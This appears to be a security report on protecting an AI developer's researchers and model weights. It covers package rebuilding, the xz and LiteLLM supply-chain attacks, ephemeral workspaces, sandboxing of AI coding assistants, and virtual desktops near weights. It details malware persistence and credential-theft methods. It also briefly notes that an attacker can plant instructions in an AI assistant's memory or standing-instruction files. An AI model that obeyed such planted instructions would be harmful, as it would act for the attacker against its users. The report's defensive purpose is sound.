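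Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular PyPI packages with two automated tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. All the releases were pure Python, with no compiled parts.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| The tool produced a package | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| The package was identical to PyPI's | 1,092 (10.5%) | 1,131 (10.8%) |
| The package was equivalent to PyPI's | 3,588 (34.3%) | 4,374 (41.9%) |

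The percentages are shares of all 10,449 releases. The last row comes from Dietrich and White's tool, which ignores differences that shouldn't affect how a package behaves, such as comments, line endings and the version of a trusted build tool. They checked its rules by careful review, not formal proof, so a mistake in a rule could hide a malicious change. But the tool doesn't cover every harmless difference, so the true number of equivalent packages is probably higher.

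A company that blocked every file that wasn't identical to its rebuilt version would reject about nine in ten of these releases. Its engineers would soon stop investigating the alerts, including any important ones.

Trouble finding the right repository or commit caused 42% of Macaron's failures, more than any other problem. OSS Rebuild couldn't rebuild LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it didn't support the project's build tool.

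### Attacks that a rebuild catches or misses

A rebuild catches malicious code that is in the published file but not in the repository. This covers many of the attacks described earlier.

| Attack | How the malicious code got in | Result of a rebuild from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first releases | Through the build cache | A clean package |
| LiteLLM, March | Direct upload | A clean package |
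| PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 | Probably a direct upload | A clean package from the existing tag |
| PyTorch Lightning 2.6.3 | Probably a direct upload | No package, because the release had no tag |
| TanStack | Through the build cache | A clean package |

The October attack on LiteLLM is harder to judge because the attackers changed the release pipeline itself. A rebuild server might have repeated the change if it followed the project's own build instructions, or left it out if it used separate ones.

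Rebuilding a package doesn't catch malicious code committed to its repository, because the server builds that code too. It also doesn't catch a new malicious package whose author publishes the source, though many attackers don't. Chainguard, which sells rebuilt libraries, says its service would have blocked the malicious GlueStack packages of 2025 because they had no usable source code. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it's plausible because a rebuild needs source code.

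A compromised build tool can also defeat a rebuild. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, their packages can match and still contain malicious code. It describes a remedy called bootstrappable builds, which builds the compiler itself from source, starting from as few ready-made programs as possible. Malka considers an attack through the compiler extremely complex. A compromised release of an ordinary Python build tool is more likely, so the build server should get its tools through a mirror that delays new releases.

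Building a Python package can also run any code its author put in it, before any comparison takes place. The build server should therefore hold no credentials worth stealing, and each build should be isolated from the others.

### The xz backdoor

The attacker who put a backdoor in xz split it between the public repository and the release archive, the bundle of source code that a project publishes with each version. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, began contributing in 2021 and could approve changes alone by the end of 2022.

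In February 2024, Jia Tan committed two new test files to the xz repository. A compression library needs oddly compressed files for its tests, so these didn't look out of place, but they contained most of the backdoor in disguised form. Freund (2024), who exposed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, notes that no test in version 5.6.0 used them.

Jia Tan released that version a day later. GitHub automatically generated an archive from the repository, and Jia Tan uploaded others by hand. The build script in the uploaded archives had extra lines that weren't in the repository. When somebody built xz from one of these archives, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into the library. On Debian and some other Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the backdoor could let the attacker run commands on the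 machine.

Most Linux distributions had practical reasons to use the uploaded archives. Maintainers often add generated setup files so that people need fewer tools to build the software. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 important Debian packages and found that only 10 used the automatic archive.

These additions also made it easier for the attacker to hide malicious code. Kekalainen, a Debian developer, writes in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that one generated script in a later, clean version of xz has over 26,000 lines. He concludes that even a diligent packager couldn't reasonably have spotted the malicious change.

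A rebuild from the repository would have produced a working copy of xz without the backdoor, because nothing would have extracted the hidden code from the disguised test files still in the repository. The rebuild alone wouldn't have revealed the attack, since the result would have looked normal. A rebuild from the uploaded archive would have included the backdoor, even if the build was reproducible.

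Somebody would have had to compare the two results to find the backdoor. Malka tried this afterwards on NixOS, another Linux distribution. He built the library from each archive, and the two copies were identical because the backdoor only activated during builds of Debian or RPM packages (the format Fedora uses), and NixOS builds neither. When he changed a setting to imitate an RPM build, the copies differed, and the backdoored one was 258 kilobytes instead of 210. A company that compares builds has to imitate the conditions under which it builds its real packages, or it may miss code that activates only there.

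In the Debian discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat objected that if Debian had used the git repository, the attacker, Jia Tan, would have committed the missing part of the backdoor there too. That is probably right, since Jia Tan could approve changes. But a reply noted that more developers build and test from the repository, so the attacker would have had to hide the backdoor from more people.

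Isolating the stages of a build could have worked even then. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that the backdoor stays out of the library if the step that compiles the code can't read the test files. Future attackers could hide their code in a file that the compiler needs, but reviewers check such files more closely than test data.

### Services that rebuild packages

Few employers would want to write build instructions for thousands of libraries, so they may use a service. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) describes Google's service, which covers Python, JavaScript and Rust packages. OSS Rebuild builds a package, removes harmless differences and compares the result with the published file. If they match, it publishes its own attestation and the build instructions. The project's maintainers don't have to do anything, so the service can cover projects that have never published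 an attestation.

Suozzo reported attestations for "thousands of packages" across the three languages. That is a small share of all public packages, but Google's *OSS Rebuild* page says the project rebuilds only the most popular ones, which make up a larger share of what Ruth installs. The page also says OSS Rebuild isn't an officially supported Google product. Companies can run it on their own servers.

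Suozzo also says that OSS Rebuild can help detect backdoors like the one in xz by monitoring builds for unusual behaviour, but Google's announcement doesn't include a test of this claim.

Chainguard serves the packages it rebuilds, so a company can use it as a source for its mirror. Jain, in *Mitigating malware in the python ecosystem with Chainguard Libraries*, says that Chainguard builds each library and all its dependencies from source. Other Chainguard pages make narrower claims. The product page says that Chainguard rebuilds popular packages and offers malware scanning and a release delay as further protection. The documentation says that rebuilding every public package is not always feasible or safe.

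An employer can't tell from these statements how many of its packages a service covers. An administrator can find out by counting how many of the versions listed in the lock files of a few real projects have been rebuilt by the service.

### PyTorch and other GPU libraries

Dietrich and White left out 1,731 releases with compiled parts, about 14% of their original sample, because neither tool builds them. Compiled packages include PyTorch and many other libraries that Ruth's work depends on.

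A GPU library has to suit the machine it runs on. NVIDIA explains that the installed driver limits which versions of CUDA, its software for running programs on GPUs, will work. The package must also contain code for the machine's GPU model. pypackaging-native, a guide to such problems, cites CuPy, a numerical library that once needed a separate package for each minor CUDA version. Compatibility has improved since CUDA 11, but not for every library. Building for seven PyTorch indexes and four Python versions would take 28 builds per release.

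The build tools have to match as well. In the forum thread *Building from source*, a user's PyTorch build failed more than halfway through its 6,662 steps because Nvidia's compiler didn't support the GPU architecture the build was targeting. In the thread *python-pytorch-cuda12.9 build error*, a user had been trying to build the package for days. The first attempts froze the computer. With half as many parallel jobs, the build ran for several hours and then failed. On the page for AUR's *python pytorch opt cuda12.9*, a user with 32 gigabytes of memory was told that the build had probably run out of memory, and guessed that building more slowly could take a few days.

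These people were working at home, and a company's build servers would be much faster. But a security team would still need someone who can fix such failures, both at first and whenever PyTorch or CUDA changed. *This Shit is Hard*, an account of rebuilding PyTorch by Chainguard, whose business is rebuilding packages, lists dependencies, build tools and compatibility between Linux systems among the problems the company had to solve.

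Some parts of packages can't be rebuilt from source. PyTorch relies on Nvidia libraries such as cuDNN, which provides fast neural-network operations, and Nvidia distributes cuDNN only in compiled form. Other packages contain precompiled copies of libraries from other projects. Anyone who downloads these files to rebuild PyTorch still has to trust whoever compiled them.

Rebuilding can also change Ruth's results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different compiler or mathematical library may order a sum differently, and training repeats such sums so many times that two runs can diverge. If Ruth tests her new method on a rebuilt PyTorch and compares it with last month's results from the published one, she may mistake a difference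 between the builds for an effect of her method. Running both on the same build avoids this, but may mean repeating an expensive experiment.

A custom build can have advantages, such as smaller size. Flox, which sells build software, reports that its CUDA build of PyTorch was about 60% of the size of the one in a standard Nix package collection. But a researcher who wants to reproduce a published result will usually prefer the build that produced it.

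### Rebuild everything, or only a small core?

Rebuilding pure-Python packages takes little computing time. Dietrich and White's rebuilds took about 24 days on one 12-core Apple computer, or less than two minutes per attempt. Most of the effort goes into dealing with the packages that fail.

At OSS Rebuild's rates, about 419 of 1,000 pure-Python releases would build and match PyPI's packages, 146 would build but not clearly match, and 435 wouldn't build. Spending ten minutes on each of the 581 unresolved releases would take an engineer about 97 hours, and many build failures take far longer than ten minutes to fix. New releases would keep adding to the backlog, and Ruth would have to wait for her library or get an exception.

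A release delay costs much less than rebuilding and stops most of the short-lived attacks in the table above. Rebuilding adds the most where a delay is weak. A seven-day delay wouldn't have stopped the malicious xz releases, but a rebuild from the repository would have kept the backdoor inactive. A rebuild also makes it safer to install an urgent security fix on its first day, because a stolen publishing token isn't enough to get malware into the rebuilt file.

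It therefore makes sense to rebuild a small core of packages and delay everything else. The core should include libraries that build reliably and either run on machines with access to model weights or handle many credentials, as LiteLLM does. Core packages should normally wait out the delay too, because rebuilding does not stop malicious commits. For PyTorch and other GPU libraries, most employers would do better to approve the published builds by exact version and hash, or to buy rebuilt ones and test them on a known experiment before switching.

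With 50 libraries in the core, the security team might have a few builds to repair each month.

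## Does rebuilding the workspace for every session remove an attacker?

Rebuilding Ruth's workspace removes the programs an attacker left in it, except any in folders that the rebuild keeps. It doesn't cancel credentials the attacker has already copied. Both points apply to the LiteLLM malware of March 2026, which stole credentials and then installed a backdoor.

### How a workspace starts and ends

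Suppose Ruth's employer moves her development tools from her laptop to an ephemeral workspace in a data centre.

1. The platform team prepares an image, a saved copy of a complete file system with the operating system, Python and the usual tools. Each image has a version number, so the team can tell which workspaces came from it.
2. The team installs the most popular libraries in the image in advance, so that researchers don't have to wait for them.
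3. When Ruth starts a session, the platform creates a new machine from the image and fetches her code from the team's repository.
4. Ruth logs in, and the login service gives the workspace credentials that expire after an hour or so. The workspace renews them while she works.
5. When she finishes, the platform deletes the machine and its disk.

The new machine may be a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own file system but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same computer. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it separates Ruth's work from her neighbours' more strongly, but it takes longer to start.

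The design depends on a clean image. If the team had built a new image during the two and a half hours when the malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI, every workspace rebuilt from it could have started with the malware, even after PyPI blocked the download. The server that builds the images should install exact versions through the mirror, which delays new releases, and the team should keep older images to go back to.

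### What survives a rebuild

Deleting everything would also delete Ruth's unfinished work, so cloud workspaces usually keep something.

GitHub Codespaces runs each developer's environment in a container on a virtual machine. GitHub's *Rebuilding the container in a codespace* explains that the /workspaces folder, which holds the code, survives a rebuild. Most changes elsewhere are lost in a rebuild but survive when a developer stops and restarts the codespace. Stopping a codespace every evening therefore removes almost nothing an attacker has left there.

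An ordinary rebuild reuses cached images to save time, while a full rebuild deletes them and downloads new ones. GitHub suggests a full rebuild to free disk space or to check that the setup still works from scratch. A full rebuild is also useful after a package compromise, because a cached image may contain the bad version.

Coder, which sells software for running workspaces, has documented a version of its product in which only the user's home directory survived a rebuild. That directory holds personal settings and often credentials, so it's convenient to keep and a good place for an attacker to hide.

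Codespaces users can keep their settings too. GitHub shows how to store them in /workspaces and run a script after each rebuild that links them back into the home directory. An attacker's changes to those settings would come back the same way. The script is also in /workspaces, which survives the rebuild, so an attacker who altered it could run code in the rebuilt container. Comparing the script with the reviewed copy in the repository before each rebuild would reveal the change.

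Other things may outlast the whole workspace:

- Shared caches. In the TanStack attack, a poisoned build cache waited almost eight hours for the release workflow to use it.
- Storage mounts, which are folders on a shared server that appear inside the workspace. Deleting the workspace only disconnects them. Some saved models use Python's pickle format, which can run code when somebody opens the file.
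- Notebooks. They contain code, so a line added to one runs when Ruth next executes it.
- The repository. The PyTorch Lightning malware added files to its victims' repositories, and a new workspace would fetch those files along with Ruth's own code.

AI coding assistants also carry state from one session to the next, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that the amount is growing. This state includes the assistant's memory and files of standing instructions. If an attacker plants an instruction there, the assistant reads it again every time it starts.

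### What the LiteLLM malware left behind

LiteLLM 1.82.8 put its Python start-up file in the folder where Python keeps its libraries. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack Part 2* (2026) points out that the malware would keep running if this file remained after an uninstall. An ordinary uninstall should remove the file, because StepSecurity found it in the package's list of files, which pip uses to decide what to delete. Deleting LiteLLM's folder by hand would leave the file in place.

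A rebuild removes the start-up file if Python's libraries are in the part of the container that gets replaced. But many researchers keep a separate set of libraries in each project's folder. In a codespace that folder is normally inside /workspaces, so a start-up file there would remain after a rebuild.

Both malicious versions also installed a backdoor, a small program that gives the attacker a way back in. The malware saved it in a hidden settings folder in the user's home directory, under a name that suggests a system monitor, and registered it as a service that Linux starts automatically. The backdoor waited five minutes, then checked the attackers' server every 50 minutes for a program to download and run.

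Rebuilding a codespace deletes this backdoor unless Ruth has linked that settings folder to /workspaces. The Coder workspace described above would keep it. Some containers don't run the Linux service manager, so the backdoor might not start by itself, but its file would remain.

The malware could also get out of the workspace. It looked for credentials for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines. If it found one with enough permissions, it started a container with special privileges on every machine in the group and used it to install a backdoor on the machine itself. Because these backdoors are on the computers underneath the containers (Trend Micro, 2026), the platform could delete Ruth's workspace and create a new one on the same infected computer.

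| What the malware left | Codespace rebuild | Rebuild that keeps only the home directory |
|---|---|---|
| Python start-up file | Removed, unless the libraries are in the project folder | Removed, unless the libraries are in the home directory |
| Backdoor in the home directory | Removed, unless linked to /workspaces | Kept |
| Downloaded program in the temporary folder, /tmp | Uncertain, because GitHub excludes /tmp from its general rule | Removed |
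| Backdoors on the cluster's machines | Kept | Kept |
| Copies of credentials on the attackers' server | Kept | Kept |

The table covers cases where the new workspace doesn't reinstall the malware. Trend Micro advises clearing package caches to prevent reinstallation, and a company with its own mirror also has to delete the copy stored there.

To protect the machines that run the workspaces, the cluster should block ordinary users from creating privileged containers, and workspaces shouldn't contain credentials that can create them. The company can also replace the machines regularly, as it does the workspaces.

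Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) recommends rebuilding critical systems from images known to be clean, but responders also have to replace the exposed credentials and check any software recently published from the affected machines.

### A one-hour token and a ninety-day key

Suppose Ruth starts a session at 9:00 and finishes at 19:00. At 9:05 she loads a compromised library, and the malware copies two credentials, a one-hour cluster token issued at 9:00 and a 90-day cloud storage key she created that morning. This time, the platform deletes everything in the workspace at 19:00.

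| Time | Cluster token | Storage key |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | The attacker can use it | The attacker can use it |
| 10:00 | It expires, but the malware can copy its replacement | Still works |
| 19:00 | The workspace is gone, so the malware gets no more replacements | Still works |
| 20:00 | Any remaining token has expired | Still works |
| 9:00 the next day | The attacker has no working token | Still works for 89 days |

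Each token lasted only an hour, but the malware could copy every new one while it was running. The attacker could therefore have used the cluster for almost ten hours, and perhaps for another hour after the session ended. Deleting the workspace stopped the supply of new tokens.

Whether rebuilding the workspace removes an attacker depends on how the workspace renews its access tokens. If it keeps a month-long renewal credential in a file, an attacker who copies the file can request new tokens from another computer after the rebuild. The platform can prevent this by issuing new tokens only to that workspace and refusing requests after deleting it.

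The attacker may also hold things that weren't in the workspace at 9:05. During the day, the cluster token might have let them download a dataset, change some code or create a new login with no expiry date. So the security team needs a record of what Ruth's account did all day, as well as a list of the credentials she had.

A one-hour session would have cut off the token much earlier, but it would not have protected the storage key, because copying a key takes moments. The LiteLLM malware sent out its stolen data before it installed the backdoor, and an attacker with a key that gives enough access may not need the backdoor.

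In the March attacks, the attackers quickly used the credentials they stole. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack Part 2* dates the theft of LiteLLM's publishing password to 23 March, a day before the malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs found that the group was already spreading malware through npm on 20 March, a day after the Trivy attack, using publishing tokens from compromised machines.

Deleting a CI machine as soon as its job finished wouldn't have prevented this. Replacing the credentials might have, but only if the victims had noticed within hours. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, expected more intrusions and extortion attempts over the following weeks because so many credentials had been stolen (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, 2026).

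### Keeping long-lived keys out of the workspace

The ninety-day key would have been safer outside the workspace. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this approach in the web version of Claude Code, the company's AI coding assistant. Each session runs in its own sandbox, which limits what programs inside it can reach, and the user's Git credentials stay outside.

To send code to GitHub, the assistant contacts a proxy, an intermediary server, using a credential with limited permissions. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for example that the code is going to the permitted branch, then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. The real token never enters the sandbox, so malware there can't copy it.

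Ruth's employer could treat her storage key the same way. The malware could still misuse the proxy while her session lasted, for instance by reading files she is allowed to read. But the next morning the attacker would have no storage key to use from another computer.

The proxy would then hold many people's keys, which would make it a valuable target. To avoid a leak like the one LiteLLM suspected in October, it shouldn't record the credentials it handles, and ordinary researchers shouldn't be able to log in to it.

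### PyTorch's build machines

PyTorch deletes some machines after every job and reuses others, and has published its reasons. In 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan found that some of its CI machines were reused between jobs. Anyone who had previously contributed to the project, even by correcting a typo, could propose a change and have code run on these machines without approval. A program left behind by one job could wait for a later job and copy that job's credentials. The researchers showed that they could have tampered with PyTorch's releases.

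They reported the problem in August 2023 to Meta, the company that created PyTorch. According to SecurityWeek, Meta told them two months later that it considered the problem mitigated, and eventually paid them a $5,000 reward. The researchers recommended isolated, ephemeral machines and approval for every change proposed by an outsider.

PyTorch had earlier chosen to make some of its ephemeral machines reusable. In *Set linux gpu instances to be non-ephemeral*, a note on a change to the project's CI, Uriegas explained that GPU machines were scarce and that reusing them would preserve capacity but leave nodes "unclean". In another change, Uriegas made more of the Linux machines reusable because creating new ones required so many requests to Amazon and GitHub that jobs could be left queuing.

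PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy* sets out the later rules. People outside the project need approval before their changes run in the CI. Every job that builds or uploads a release must run on a cloud machine that the project obtains for that job and returns afterwards. Release builds can't use the shared build cache, and PyTorch says this makes them much slower than its everyday builds. PyTorch keeps the credentials for uploading releases to PyPI out of GitHub's secret storage, so someone has to do an extra step by hand.

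PyTorch didn't apply the strictest rule everywhere. To save capacity, some test machines still ran unrelated jobs one after another. The project assumed that an attacker might control one of these machines, so it avoided storing secrets where those jobs could reach them. It also warned people not to run files from everyday builds on any machine with access to sensitive information.

This arrangement may have changed since the document was written. PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups* reports that the CI moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

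An AI developer could divide its machines in a similar way. It could reuse machines for tests that need no credentials and, after each job, delete those that handle releases or model weights. That costs less than replacing every machine after every job, but it only works if the reused machines hold no credentials.

### What daily rebuilds cost a researcher

If 500 researchers each start a workspace every morning and it takes five minutes to start, they wait a total of about 42 hours a day. With a ten-second start, they wait about 1.4 hours. If each researcher starts a new workspace for each of ten tasks a day, the total is about 14 hours even with ten-second starts.

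The wait depends partly on the type of isolation. Anthropic's comparison of its own products lists a low-latency sandbox built into the operating system, a container that has to start, and a virtual machine that has to boot fully. Coder lets users schedule the rebuild for the start of their working day, so the workspace can be ready when Ruth arrives, but she would still have to wait if she wanted another one at three in the afternoon.

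Prebuilt images save time only for the libraries they contain. GPU libraries can take up several gigabytes, so Ruth will notice the delay if the image lacks the PyTorch build she needs. The team can make a separate image for each common setup, but then it has to rebuild every image whenever a shared library needs a security fix.

Notebooks lose work less obviously, because saving one keeps its code and visible results but not the data the code has loaded into memory. If Ruth spent 40 minutes preparing a dataset yesterday, she has to run that part again today unless she saved the prepared data to storage. She can write scripts that save their progress, which also helps when a machine crashes, but writing them takes time she would rather spend on a quick experiment.

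Ruth may also have to queue for a GPU. Deleting a workspace that includes one returns the GPU to the shared pool, and somebody else may take it overnight. Letting her keep it would leave expensive hardware idle. Her employer can avoid this choice by giving her a workspace without a GPU for writing code and having her submit heavy work to the cluster, although she then can't test small changes on a GPU as easily.

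Some work has to continue after the session ends. A training run may last three days, and if it has only Ruth's one-hour token, it may be unable to save its results once her workspace is gone. It's better to give each run its own identity than a long-lived key, which people are often tempted to use. The identity can read the data the run needs, write to one folder and renew its token only until the run finishes.

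Malware in Ruth's workspace could also submit a job to the cluster, and deleting the workspace wouldn't stop that job. After an infection, the security team has to check every job submitted under Ruth's account that day, and may have to stop a genuine training run while it checks.

### Fewer permission prompts in a sandbox

Isolation can also save people time. Claude Code normally asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of these requests, and the company concluded that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who answers dozens a day is unlikely to read each one carefully.

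In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox that lets the assistant work in one folder and connect only to approved servers. The assistant can run commands within those limits without asking, but the user gets a request if it tries to reach anything else. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal use.

This is the company's figure for its own product, and its report doesn't include the number of people measured or the amount of working time they saved. The sandbox is also not an ephemeral workspace, because it can run on the user's ordinary laptop and changes to files in the project folder persist. Anthropic warns in its documentation on sandbox environments that a program with write access to the project can still modify the code.

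The same idea could still help Ruth. Her employer could give her an ephemeral workspace with no long-lived credentials and no route to the weights, and let her install new libraries there without asking anyone. A compromised release would have little to steal, and the damage would mostly end with the session. To submit work to the cluster, she would need a stricter workspace that allows only approved packages. Code moved between the two would need to be checked, since it could bring a malicious dependency with it.

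The limits need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Ruth might go a week without a permission prompt and then lose an afternoon because a new tool needs a server that nobody has approved.

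## What does a virtual desktop near the weights prevent?

A virtual desktop keeps the model weights, and the code that uses them, off Ruth's laptop, which only displays a picture of the remote screen. A thief or malware searching the laptop's files won't find the weights. But an attacker who controls the laptop can see what Ruth sees and type as her. The design therefore protects a file of several terabytes much better than it protects an idea short enough to read on one screen.

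If Ruth can download files from an ephemeral workspace, her laptop may still hold copies after the platform deletes the workspace. An employer can combine ephemeral workspaces with virtual desktops by creating each desktop from a clean image.

### Pixels out, keystrokes in

When Ruth presses a key, her laptop sends the keystroke to a gateway, a server at the edge of the controlled network that checks her login. The gateway passes the keystroke to her virtual desktop, which redraws the screen and sends back the part that changed. Her editor, notebooks and files stay inside the controlled network, so opening a file doesn't put a copy on her laptop.

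The desktop doesn't need to hold the weights either. Ruth can use it to submit jobs to the cluster, which loads the weights and returns results.

Virtual desktop software usually also offers ways to move data between the two machines. How much protection remains depends on these features.

| Feature | What can get out if it is on | Safer setting near the weights | What Ruth loses |
|---|---|---|---|
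| Clipboard | Any text she copies, and in some products files | Paste in, but not out | Copying an error message into a web search |
| File transfer | Whole folders | Off, with a separate reviewed route for results | Moving a chart straight into her slides |
| Printing | Paper copies, or a PDF saved on the laptop | Off | Reading a long document on paper |
| USB devices | Whatever fits on a memory stick | Off, except for approved devices such as her login key | Plugging in other equipment |
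| Screen recording | Everything she displays, as images | Blocked | Showing her work in a video call |

For the third security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting or blocking screen capture, printing and copying to unmanaged applications, with approved and monitored exceptions. They also recommend banning USB drives and barring personal laptops from accessing sensitive research, even through a remote desktop.

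The server can enforce the first four settings in the table by refusing to send the data. Screen recording is harder to block because the picture has already reached the laptop. Blocking it depends on the laptop's software, which malware may control, and doesn't stop someone from using a phone camera.

Strict settings can also lead people to photograph their screens. If Ruth can't copy a 40-line error message, she may photograph it and search for it on her phone, which puts company code on a personal device. Her employer might do better to allow short copies out, perhaps 500 characters at a time, and log them. Somebody could still copy out a valuable idea that way, but the security team would have a record.

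### What an attacker on the laptop can still do

Suppose Ruth's laptop had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March 2026. With a virtual desktop, her cloud keys and cluster token would have been on the server, so the credential-stealing malware in that release would have missed them. It might still have found a login session for the desktop, which is one reason to check the connecting machine as well as the user.

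A person controlling the malware could also watch the screen, wait until Ruth had logged in and type commands in her session. The server would receive the keystrokes from the right laptop under the right login. The attacker could read code, change a shared script or submit a job to the cluster. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, as OpenAI did in 2024, limits what the attacker can reach this way.

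A virtual desktop also doesn't stop Ruth from installing a compromised release on the desktop itself. The malware would run inside the controlled network, closer to the weights than if she had installed it on her laptop. The desktop therefore needs its own package mirror and restrictions on outgoing traffic. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) similarly proposes isolated machines, no inbound internet, controlled package installation and secure GPU access for training AI on hazardous biological data.

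### Why one screen can be enough

A screen with 50 lines of 80 characters shows about four kilobytes of text. At one screen per second, copying one terabyte would take almost eight years. But a single screen could show an entire new training trick in a few lines of code.

An attacker with programs on both the desktop and the laptop might get data out faster by hiding it in the picture, but no faster than the connection allows. If the company limits each desktop's video stream to 10 megabits per second, sending one terabyte takes at least 222 hours, or about 28 eight-hour days. A higher limit gives Ruth a sharper picture but weakens the protection, so the security team also has to look for sessions that send unusual amounts.

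No such limit protects ideas like this, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights in their July 2026 report. These insights are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided they have the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

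Virtual desktops can add to this risk by letting Ruth work in more places, such as on a train or at a conference, where strangers can see her screen more easily than in the office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hackers working with permission tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. The hackers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and almost half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered sensitive information in general, so it doesn't show how easily somebody could recognise and remember a training method.

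At RAND's fourth security level, staff may work remotely only from approved fixed locations and must use privacy filters on their screens. At the fifth, they can't work remotely on the protected insights at all.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise compartmentalisation most, which means giving people access only to the ideas they need for their work. An employer can do this by giving each project its own virtual desktop and its own part of the network. An attacker on Ruth's laptop would then see only her project. But Ruth might also be unable to see a colleague's solution to the problem she is working on.

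Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase could reveal code in its suggestions to people who have no permission to open it. Separate desktops won't prevent this if they share the assistant, so it needs to follow the permissions of the person using it.

### Trusted research environments

Researchers who study medical records and social data have long worked in controlled environments of this kind, usually called trusted research environments or data safe havens in Britain. Many of these environments follow the "Five Safes", which *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) lists as safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. In a safe setting, data can enter or leave only through approved channels. Safe outputs are results that staff have checked to ensure they reveal nothing about individuals.

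*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) describes several British examples. Dementias Platform UK uses a virtual desktop, so the data never reaches researchers' own machines. The UK Data Service's Secure Lab allows remote access from within the UK but prevents downloads.

Arenas and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed five levels of protection. The institute's Data Safe Haven uses this approach. According to *Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023), the Data Safe Haven helps data owners classify their data and automatically sets up matching cloud infrastructure.

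| Tier | What it covers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public information | Somebody has classified it wrongly |
| 1 | Unpublished work that would do no harm if it got out | Losing a competitive advantage |
| 2 | Data with identities reliably disguised, and low-risk confidential data | Researchers bypassing the rules, or data that can still identify people |
| 3 | Most personal data, and commercially or politically sensitive information | Attackers breaking in |
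| 4 | Data that could endanger people, or attract states and serious organised crime | Attackers joining the project team |

The tier applies to a piece of work, including the planned analysis and tools, because combining harmless datasets can produce sensitive results. The lead researcher and the data's owner must agree on the tier, along with an independent referee for Tier 2 and above. While they decide, the data is normally kept in a Tier 3 environment. If they can't agree but still want to go ahead, the highest proposed tier applies. Each piece of work then gets its own environment.

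Arenas and colleagues also set separate policies at each tier for which software researchers can bring in. A referee can review incoming code as well as outgoing results.

An AI developer could classify experiments in the same way. Ruth could test her training method on a small public model at Tier 0 or 1, with no virtual desktop. Running the same code on an unreleased frontier model would fit the description of Tier 4 and need the strict environment.

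Putting everything in the strict environment could make security worse. Arenas and colleagues warn of "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers copy data to their own devices because the rules get in their way. Others may avoid a project if its security is too cumbersome. The Turing team considers itself morally responsible for breaches that happen because researchers chose not to use its facilities. These points are plausible, since Ruth's phone is always within reach, but the team presents them as assumptions about its users, so they are weaker evidence than a survey of researchers would be.

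*Use Cases for High Performance Research Desktops* (2024) claims that virtual desktops can also make secure environments dramatically easier to use. Its example is Indiana University, which gave researchers from several universities access to graphical statistics programs such as SPSS and RStudio. Someone who had only a text window before would probably welcome this, but Ruth, who is used to a fast laptop, probably would not.

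The company also has to pay people to check the results that researchers take off the desktop. *A multi-language toolkit* describes output checking as complex and often expensive manual work, and quotes a warning from the British programme DARE UK about staff shortages. If 500 AI researchers each wanted to take out four results a day and each check took five minutes, the company would need about 21 people to check them. It would spend less if researchers read results on the desktop and staff checked only those that have to leave.

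The rules for checking statistics also don't transfer easily to AI. In 2019, Arenas and colleagues knew of no guidelines for checking the output of complex machine-learning methods.

### The SL5 Standard's weight enclaves

The strictest design for people who work with weights comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from AI developers and is trying to work out how to reach RAND's fifth security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, of the project's requirements.

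Under this draft, model development takes place on a network with no outside connections. That network contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave must be in a single building or site. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so even an undetected thief couldn't get the weights out in a useful amount of time. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

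Ruth couldn't connect from home. Any system with network access to the protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a physically secured area without wireless devices, cameras or microphones, where at least two authorised people must be present. A laptop displaying a desktop on the protected network has network access to that information, so the rule appears to exclude ordinary remote desktops. Ruth could still work from another city if her employer built a Red Zone there, because the network can connect several sites through encrypted links.

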